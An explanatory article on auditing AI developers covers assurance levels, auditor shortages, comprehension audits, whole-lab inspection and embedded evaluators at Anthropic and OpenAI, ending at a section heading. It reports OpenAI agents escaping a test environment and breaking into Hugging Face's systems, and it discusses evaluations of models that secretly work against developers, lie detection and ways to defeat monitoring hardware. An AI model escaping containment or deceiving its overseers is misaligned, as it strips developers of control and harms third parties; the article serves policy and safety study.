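# Automated and architecture-based verification as alternatives to human auditing of AI development

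## What an audit of AI development checks, and who or what can do it

An audit of AI development is an independent examination of a developer, meaning a company or other body that trains AI models. The auditor uses non-public information to examine the developer's claims, systems and working practices. Accountants have long done something similar for company finances, but the practice is new for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 outside assessments were voluntary, only a few developers took part, and most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user.

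On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, with annual audits due from 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier laws in California and New York, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, mostly left developers to assess and disclose their own risks (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). In early December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). How much anyone should conclude from such an audit depends on which claims the auditor checks and how much the developer lets them see.

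### Audits and a developer's own tests

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its two parts are verification and evaluation. Verification determines whether a specific claim, such as a figure for how much computing went into a model, is true. Evaluation measures a property, such as how good a model is at writing malicious code, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. Together they produce assurance, which is the confidence an outsider can justifiably place in the auditor's conclusion.

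Developers test their own models too, often at length, and they know those models better than anyone. But people who have worked closely together can talk each other out of their doubts, and a company hurrying towards a release has a reason to stop looking for problems. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about manufacturers that certify their own work. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) also point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside the company. Outside critics are more credible but see very little. An audit is meant to give independent reviewers the access that insiders have.

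Some evidence suggests that outside testing works. Government institutes in the UK and the US tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These cases don't show how many problems the institutes missed.

Good records, as well as access, make a system easier to audit. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency. An auditor can examine a model even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers, provided the developer has kept good logs, documents and records of its data. If a developer publishes a great deal but keeps poor records, an auditor has little to check.

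Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three things together: a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what that hardware is doing, and the way the company makes decisions. They think testing only the best-known model invites what they call an abstraction error, a finding that is right about the part examined and wrong about the whole. The flagship product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. A developer may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat may help with it when software splits the task into many innocent-looking steps. Defenses on the public service do little good if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server.

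### Claims about process, behaviour and safety

Every check involves one party that makes a claim and must support it, and another that examines the support. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls them the "prover" and the "verifier", terms borrowed from computer security. The prover is usually a developer, but under a treaty it could be a government answering for the companies on its territory. The check gives the verifier a degree of confidence in the claim. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly defines verification mechanisms as tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

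How much confidence is possible depends heavily on the kind of claim.

Claims about process concern what a developer did. For example, a developer might claim that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute (the processing power used to train or run a model), or that the model now serving customers is the one the auditor tested. These claims are either true or false, and the work leaves physical traces because chips run for a certain time, draw power and exchange data.

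The hard part is completeness, which requires that the verifier see everything relevant. A developer can report one training run honestly and omit another. Baker and colleagues therefore split the verifier's job into four questions: whether the developer used its declared compute as it said, whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, whether the known computing clusters were used for anything else, and whether there are undeclared clusters. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the verifier is worst at answering, so a verification scheme is roughly as good as its handling of that question.

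Claims about behaviour concern what a model does in tests, for example that it scores below a set threshold when testers ask it for help in making a biological weapon. The verifier sees only a sample of the model's behaviour, so another tester with more time or better prompts might find an ability that the first one missed.

A safety claim, such as the claim that releasing a model will not lead to a mass-casualty attack, goes further. It covers future situations and the actions of strangers, which no list of tests can exhaust. Baker and colleagues stress that even after someone has established that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark, a separate analysis is needed of whether such rules address the danger. A claim about the development process can likewise be true of a dangerous model. Developers can bridge the gap with a safety case, which is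 a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. An auditor can check each piece of evidence, but whether the evidence as a whole shows that the system is safe remains a matter of judgement.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, in January 2026. The access in the table is cumulative. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and "inference" means running it to produce outputs.

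| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks, sometimes a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
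| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of compute use; full safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
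| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | All models, including their weights; training data; detailed accounts of compute use; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; compromised hardware supply chains |
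| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware samples for destructive testing; inspections of sites at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors look for error and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-1 auditors take most of what the company says at face value, while AAL-2 auditors gather most of their own evidence but trust that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors look for fraud. AAL-3 auditors still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works, and someone who believed the company would exploit any opening would not rely on their findings where the stakes were very high.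 AAL-4 is meant to satisfy such a person. The proposal borrows AAL-4's standard from arms control, and agreements between the United States and China are one possible use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, only AAL-1 had been used in practice. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible, so the entries for those levels under "can detect" are design goals that nobody had tested.

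In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which is a carefully limited claim about behaviour. In the one for AAL-4, they report that hardware records confirm that the developer kept to agreed restrictions on further training for dangerous abilities, which is a claim about process. A higher level gives far more confidence in a finding, but it does not by itself make a finding about process a finding about safety.

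### Human, software and hardware routes

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief from June 2025, lists four routes by which someone could check a developer:

- Human-led audits, in which an institution examines the developer. They require some access and some trust.
- Software mechanisms, which create records of what the developer did that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography.
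- Hardware mechanisms, in which the computing equipment itself supplies evidence of what it ran.
- Whistleblower protections, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employer says.

Lawmakers have so far focused mostly on human auditing, modelled on accounting firms. California has set up a register of AI auditors and barred unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting audits, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a survey of state laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition.

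According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one advantage of hardware-based checks is that they do not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee uses of AI as these grow larger and more numerous. In its brief, the Board considered several process claims verifiable at the time or soon after, including claims about the amount and allocation of compute, the location of chips, the origin of training data, and whether a developer had followed its testing procedures. The Board adds that, whatever the method, many properties of the models themselves are difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them.

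In practice the routes overlap. Baker and colleagues propose combining security features inside chips, devices attached to the chips from outside, and three sources of human evidence: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They expect the human sources to be ready soonest, but consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends heavily on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. The upper Assurance Levels also combine technical and human checks. AAL-4 calls for surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and hardware attestation, in which the equipment produces a signed statement of what software or model it is running.

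The UN brief's four routes do not include using an AI system as the auditor. An AI auditor would do some or all of the work of a human-led audit, reading the records and questioning the model. Baker and colleagues briefly mention this possibility for tests inside a sealed computing environment, and note that human testers there would pose more of a confidentiality problem.

### Two senses of "architecture"

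"Architecture-based" verification can refer to the architecture of either the computing infrastructure or the AI system itself. The infrastructure consists of the chips, networks and data centres on which developers train and run their models, and checks built into it produce evidence about what was computed. The AI system's architecture is the way its designers put it together, and the hope is to design a system whose structure allows a mathematical proof about what it will do.

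Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. There are four positions on how to respond. Some people think human inspectors can keep up if they work inside the developer as embedded evaluators, with nearly the same access as its staff. Others would give much of the work to AI auditors, because they think only AI can read and test as fast as AI-driven development produces things to examine. Supporters of checks in the infrastructure want evidence from chips and data centres, so that audits depend less on the developer's word or the auditor's time. The most ambitious position is that developers should build AI systems that they can prove meet a safety specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must never do or must always do.

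Of the four, only the last could settle a safety claim outright, and only if the formal specification captures what people meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which deals with AI-produced research results, notes that a formal proof shows that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but not that the statement is what the author meant. Similarly, an AI system could meet its specification and still cause the harm that people wanted to prevent.

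## Why human auditors may fall behind

Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. People have not become comparably faster at learning to audit.

Four things hold human auditors back. Few people have the skills, and findings go out of date quickly. AI does so much of the research that a developer's own staff may not understand it. Auditors also have to start almost from scratch with each new developer, because most of what they learn at one company is secret and specific to that company.

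### Few people have the skills

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise that mirrors the development team role for role, because it can't audit a job that none of its members know. A specialist in training data may well miss a flaw in the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips. Since the team only has to match roles, a dozen people might cover a company of thousands, but each of them has to be good enough to question the engineers who do the work. Chiodo doesn't think documents can make up for missing expertise. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

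AI developers want to hire the same people who could audit them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". It had only 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like the team to be many times larger and could already raise the money, but couldn't find the people.

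Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reached a similar conclusion about the whole field, and added that training new auditors may take longer than many supporters of audits realise. In October, six METR staff, about a sixth of its summer headcount, were due to receive employee-like access at a single developer, Anthropic.

Rules that protect auditors' independence further shrink the pool of available auditors. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. These are sensible, but they would keep engineers out of auditing for the first few months after they leave a developer, when their knowledge is fresh and they are most useful.

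Older industries differ in who audits them. In aviation, public bodies write the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. In telecoms, private auditors collect and judge security information about radio devices, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Across nine industries, the case for using a public body, or auditors it appoints, is stronger when the product is more critical. When less is at stake, the choice depends more on who has, or could build up, the staff, expertise and access.

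The high stakes of the most advanced AI are a reason to use public auditors, but most of the expertise is in private companies. Irwin found that most Americans working on audit schemes assume that government would be too slow. Critics already say that the Food and Drug Administration is too slow to approve drugs. So far, only states have passed American laws for ongoing oversight of AI, and they have smaller budgets than the federal government.

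### Findings go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because the developer may change the model or the software around it, and users may start using the model in new ways.

Even a well-placed auditor can be months behind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed models as they had stood on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. Such a warning is less useful when it arrives months late. METR published a more current assessment of Anthropic's research on the same day, so the lag varies by question.

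Legislators are considering similar intervals. A Massachusetts bill, which Irwin describes as going further than the Illinois law, would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If a finding can become misleading within weeks, even evaluations every four months would leave long periods uncovered.

Auditors also have more versions of a model to examine than the public sees. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the version about to be released. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo, that problem arose much earlier in development,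 and no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Some of the worst risks may come from models that developers use internally long before release. An auditor who accepts this argument has to examine many versions of a model over months.

Tests also become outdated. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes models outgrowing existing benchmarks, which stop being informative once every new model scores highly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported from METR's evaluations that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.

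Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. People would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and a major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Things that change fast would be left to software, which would monitor them continuously. This would help a good deal, because the way a company makes decisions doesn't usually change from week to week.

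### Developers' own staff may not understand the work

Auditors find out how a system works partly by asking its developers. This is much less useful if the developers had an AI build the system and never looked closely at the result.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects evidence that this is happening. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic said that by August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The person can do this without understanding the result. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

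Bodkin and colleagues then tried to measure how much attention people pay to new code. Developers' internal records are private, so the researchers used open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Contributors submit changes as "pull requests", which other people can review and comment on before the project accepts them. The data covered 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. The researchers compared the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026 with a baseline of the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests.

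They counted a request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They also counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of changed code, capping each reviewer at 20 comments per request so that a few very talkative people could not distort the figures.

The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than at the baseline. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the baseline rate for requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. But the share of requests that got any human review stayed at about 80% for those without detectable AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it, though that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor.

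The big drop in review was among 42 accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of requests. People reviewed about half of such requests in early 2024, but fewer than 30% later. Among repositories that were active throughout, the figure was 40%.

People still look at most changes, but they comment much less on each line. Output nearly tripled while comments per line fell by somewhat more than half, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over far more code. That would suggest reviewers have a fairly fixed amount of attention.

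The study provides limited evidence about leading developers. Fewer comments could mean that the code has become more repetitive or needs less correction. The decline among requests with no sign of AI is hard to interpret because the methods detect only traceable AI use (17% of requests by the end) and miss an unknown amount. Open-source projects also work differently from private laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention.

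One proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which tests whether a research team understands its own work. An outside expert picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce answers. At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect of the design, the code and the process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. If the team fails, the developer has to pause any release that depends on the work until the gap in understanding is fixed.

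A small random sample of such audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if 25% of contributions would fail, 44 if 10% would, and 90 if 5% would. The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of contributions, so in this respect auditors can keep up with growing output. But random sampling, though it can detect a general loss of understanding, is nearly useless for finding a single dangerous change. If one contribution in 10,000 were sabotaged, 90 random audits would have less than a 1% chance of including it.

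Comprehension audits also need examiners as expert as the people they examine, so the shortage of skills remains a problem. Regulators already examine the operators of nuclear plants in a similar way, but engineers understand the principles of a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model. No developer has tried a comprehension audit yet.

Outside experts with good access can also struggle to interpret what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were significantly unsure how to combine it.

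### Little carries over from one developer to the next

Every developer has its own code, internal tools, record-keeping and habits. Bodkin and colleagues expect an auditor to need the same kind of introduction as a new technical employee, and their trial plan allows about two weeks for it.

Auditors can carry general skills and some tests from one company to another, but mostly not detailed findings, because those are commercial secrets. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its October assessment, explaining that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." An auditor who discovers a useful warning sign at one company may therefore be unable to tell colleagues at another. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure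 agreement. This protects the developer but prevents even people in the same audit firm from pooling what they know.

An auditor with many clients must also guard many companies' secrets. *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a hostile account of METR's work by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, cites two lapses that METR disclosed in August. Someone used a stolen key to spend about $600,000 of METR's computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, and a software bug exposed unpublished evaluation data.

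How much this bottleneck matters depends on how many companies need a deep audit. Bodkin and colleagues worry that the few leading developers are too small a market to support many independent auditors. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that the stakes extend to the banks, social media platforms and news organisations through which most people encounter AI. Auditing all of those companies as closely as a leading developer would be hopeless, and probably unnecessary. The number that need a deep audit could still grow well beyond today's handful if more companies learn to train very capable models, not counting developers outside any audit regime.

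### What an audit costs and consumes

The budget of AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to develop standards for AI audits, gives a rough idea of what skilled staff cost. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, which is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, an audit that occupied three people for four weeks would cost a little over $100,000.

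A narrow audit can take much less time. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial in which two full-time auditors would carry out 22 comprehension audits in about three months. They estimate that the trial would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours from the developer's staff.

Computing can be a large expense. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Ottenheimer, they also used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI had donated, to run an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Those 18 person-days would cost less than a tenth as much at AVERI's average cost, although the researchers presumably did more work off site.

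In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied such needs by training small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job on three tasks. They varied how much access each probe had to the model's internals, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, the probe made 4 to 100 queries per estimate. More queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access did.
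- To detect a developer passing off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, the probe used 1 to 1,400 queries per model. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive.
- To detect lies by four language models, the probe used 100 to 3,000 queries per model. Access to the first layer of internal calculations was crucial, while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly.

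The three resources can partly substitute for one another, so if a developer refuses an auditor deeper access, the auditor may be able to ask for more queries or computing instead. These quantities are strikingly small, which matters for the capacity problem. The largest probe in the lie-detection task had 30,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), while the models it examined had between 24 billion and 72 billion. Once someone has built a test like this, running it again takes little computing. But Goyal and colleagues did not count the human work of deciding what to test and building the probe. They also knew the right answers in advance, which an auditor in the field does not. Their results suggest that machines can do a lot of the repetitive checking, but are little help in estimating how many experts an audit needs.

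### How many auditors would it take?

This example, with inputs assumed for illustration, shows how the bottlenecks combine. Suppose 20 developers each make 10 changes a year that are important enough to audit, and each audit takes three auditors four weeks. Auditing every change would take 20 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 2,400 auditor-weeks a year, or about 52 auditors working 46 weeks each.

If the number of changes doubled and the number of developers tripled, the total would rise sixfold, to about 313 auditors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as the year before. The doubling is therefore plausible, though the tripling is more speculative.

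| Assumptions | Developers | Audits per developer per year | Auditor-weeks per audit | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 10 | 12 | 52 |
| Twice the changes, three times the developers | 60 | 20 | 12 | 313 |
| The same, auditing only the riskiest fifth of changes | 60 | 4 | 12 | 63 |
| Starting case with eight specialists per audit | 20 | 10 | 32 | 139 |
| One annual audit and three evaluations, as in the Massachusetts bill | 20 | 4 | 12 | 21 |
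| Only the six companies in the White House pledges | 6 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

Even 313 people is a small number for most professions, and at AVERI's cost per person, employing them would take about $145 million a year. But 313 is nine times METR's staff in the summer of 2026, and Barnes was already struggling to hire. Whether the field could grow that much depends on how fast it can train people. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask" but that she did not think the challenge was insurmountable.

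The number of changes that need an audit is the most important assumption. The inputs are multiplied together, so the same percentage error in any of them has the same effect, but this one has by far the widest range of defensible values. Counting only major releases might give two a year, which would take about 10 auditors in the starting case, while counting every significant update to a model or its safeguards might give 50, which would take 261. This input also rises most directly as AI speeds up research.

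The time per audit is uncertain for a different reason. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, auditors could not answer some questions confidently, however many were hired or however long they worked.

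Learning each developer's systems adds little to the total workload if auditors stay at one developer. Two weeks of preparation for three auditors at each of 20 developers comes to 120 auditor-weeks, or 5% on top of the starting case. Preparing a new team for every audit would add 50%. Long postings save much of this time, but Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to rotate so that new people review each team's work.

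Auditing fewer changes is the best way to help human auditors keep up. Checking only the riskiest fifth would cut the number of auditors needed from 313 to 63, and reusing automated tests would reduce the work on each change. But someone has to decide which changes are riskiest. Auditors who leave this to the developer depend on the judgement they are supposed to check. To decide for themselves, they would have to see every change and understand it well enough to rank its risk.

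## The case for human inspectors with full access

Developers already keep records of every change and decide who may read them, so auditors mostly just need permission. Supporters of human inspection think getting that permission is the main obstacle. They also think a small team with full access will learn more than a large team without it, and that this approach needs no new technology.

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is good evidence for using human inspectors with full access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

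They also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed from the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Adding more evaluators could not have revealed this discrepancy without access to the private report.

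Access also matters because many risks depend on how a company handles its models. Apollo Research gives two examples: whether a developer's monitoring covers every place it runs a model, and what staff do when they see worrying behaviour. Testers can't learn either by sending the model more questions.

### Whole-lab inspection

The most ambitious version of the idea is whole-lab inspection, set out in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (August 2026). It responds to sceptics who think the United States and China can't agree to slow AI development until better monitoring technology exists. They expect both governments to refuse any monitoring that exposes trade secrets, and they consider privacy-preserving monitoring too easy to defeat, since a determined state might extract cryptographic keys from the hardware or even use lasers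 to flip bits in a chip.

The commentary's answer is to do without that technology and let each country's inspectors into the other's AI companies. They would have:

- physical access to offices and data centres, where they would work alongside employees and could examine the hardware by hand;
- read-only access to company communications, work logs and code;
- records of what the company's computing equipment was doing;
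- the right to question employees about their work.

Full read-only access would let inspectors see about as much as a company's head of information security can. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of experiments and computing jobs. Setting up the inspections could then require only combining these systems and letting inspectors read them.

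Suppose the two countries banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own. Inspectors would start with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether they were research into making models more capable. They could also limit how long AI agents worked unsupervised and track how much compute the company used to run its own models internally. To check limits on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product, they would measure how much a model had improved and look at what the training tasks covered.

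Broad access would make these inspections hard to cheat. A developer hiding a large training run would have to keep it out of the compute records, the code and the staff's messages, and everyone who worked on it would have to lie convincingly to inspectors in person. Keeping all of this consistent for months would be much harder than forging one set of logs.

Judging what research is for would be harder. Under the proposal, developers could continue safety training as long as it did not greatly increase a model's general abilities, but much research improves both safety and general abilities. Someone would have to rule on borderline cases, probably often and over the objections of people who know the work better. Inspectors can also check only the sites they know about. To find hidden ones, AI Frontiers relies mainly on the small number of companies that make advanced chips.

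### Arms control and trade secrets

The commentary's precedent is nuclear arms control. For more than two decades, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted warheads because their governments didn't trust each other. This is decent evidence that rivals will accept intrusive visits when they fear the alternative enough.

The comparison with warhead inspections is weaker in what the inspectors look at. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads an AI company's code and experiment logs learns a great deal about how to build its models.

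AI Frontiers replies that states can get hold of these secrets anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on their company's internal messaging system. A government could also bribe or coerce insiders, hack the company's systems, or hide spyware in the hardware the company buys. On this view, if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon have the same methods, so the leading country would lose little by allowing inspection.

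This is plausible for a determined intelligence service, but stealing some secrets eventually is different from being able to read all of them at once. Developers still behave as if they have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because it might have helped other developers. If the agreement later collapsed, each side would also keep what its inspectors had learned.

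Two governments might still think inspection is worth the drawbacks, and the commentary presents a slowdown as a question of political will. The objection is much weaker for inspection within one country, where the inspectors don't report to a foreign rival.

### What developers have agreed to

The arrangements developers have tried are more modest. In his September essay, Dario Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. In the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he wanted these evaluators to check that companies kept their safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and cited the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.

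Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reported that METR's six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto publication.

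That is a real change from June, a few months earlier, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the details:

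- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model is rewarded for good results). It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
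- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares three of the arrangements. Its entries for the OpenAI pilots draw on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that Mowshowitz quotes.

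| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff | A handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only; selected tests and many transcripts |
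| Redaction | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators may reveal about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on the redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
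| Other limits on publication | No veto | Nothing learned from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it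 expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo also considers the limits on its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

If these pilots find little, that will be weak evidence against full access, because no inspector at OpenAI has had it. METR's placement at Anthropic is a better test, but it has been running for only a few months.

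### Would the inspectors stay independent?

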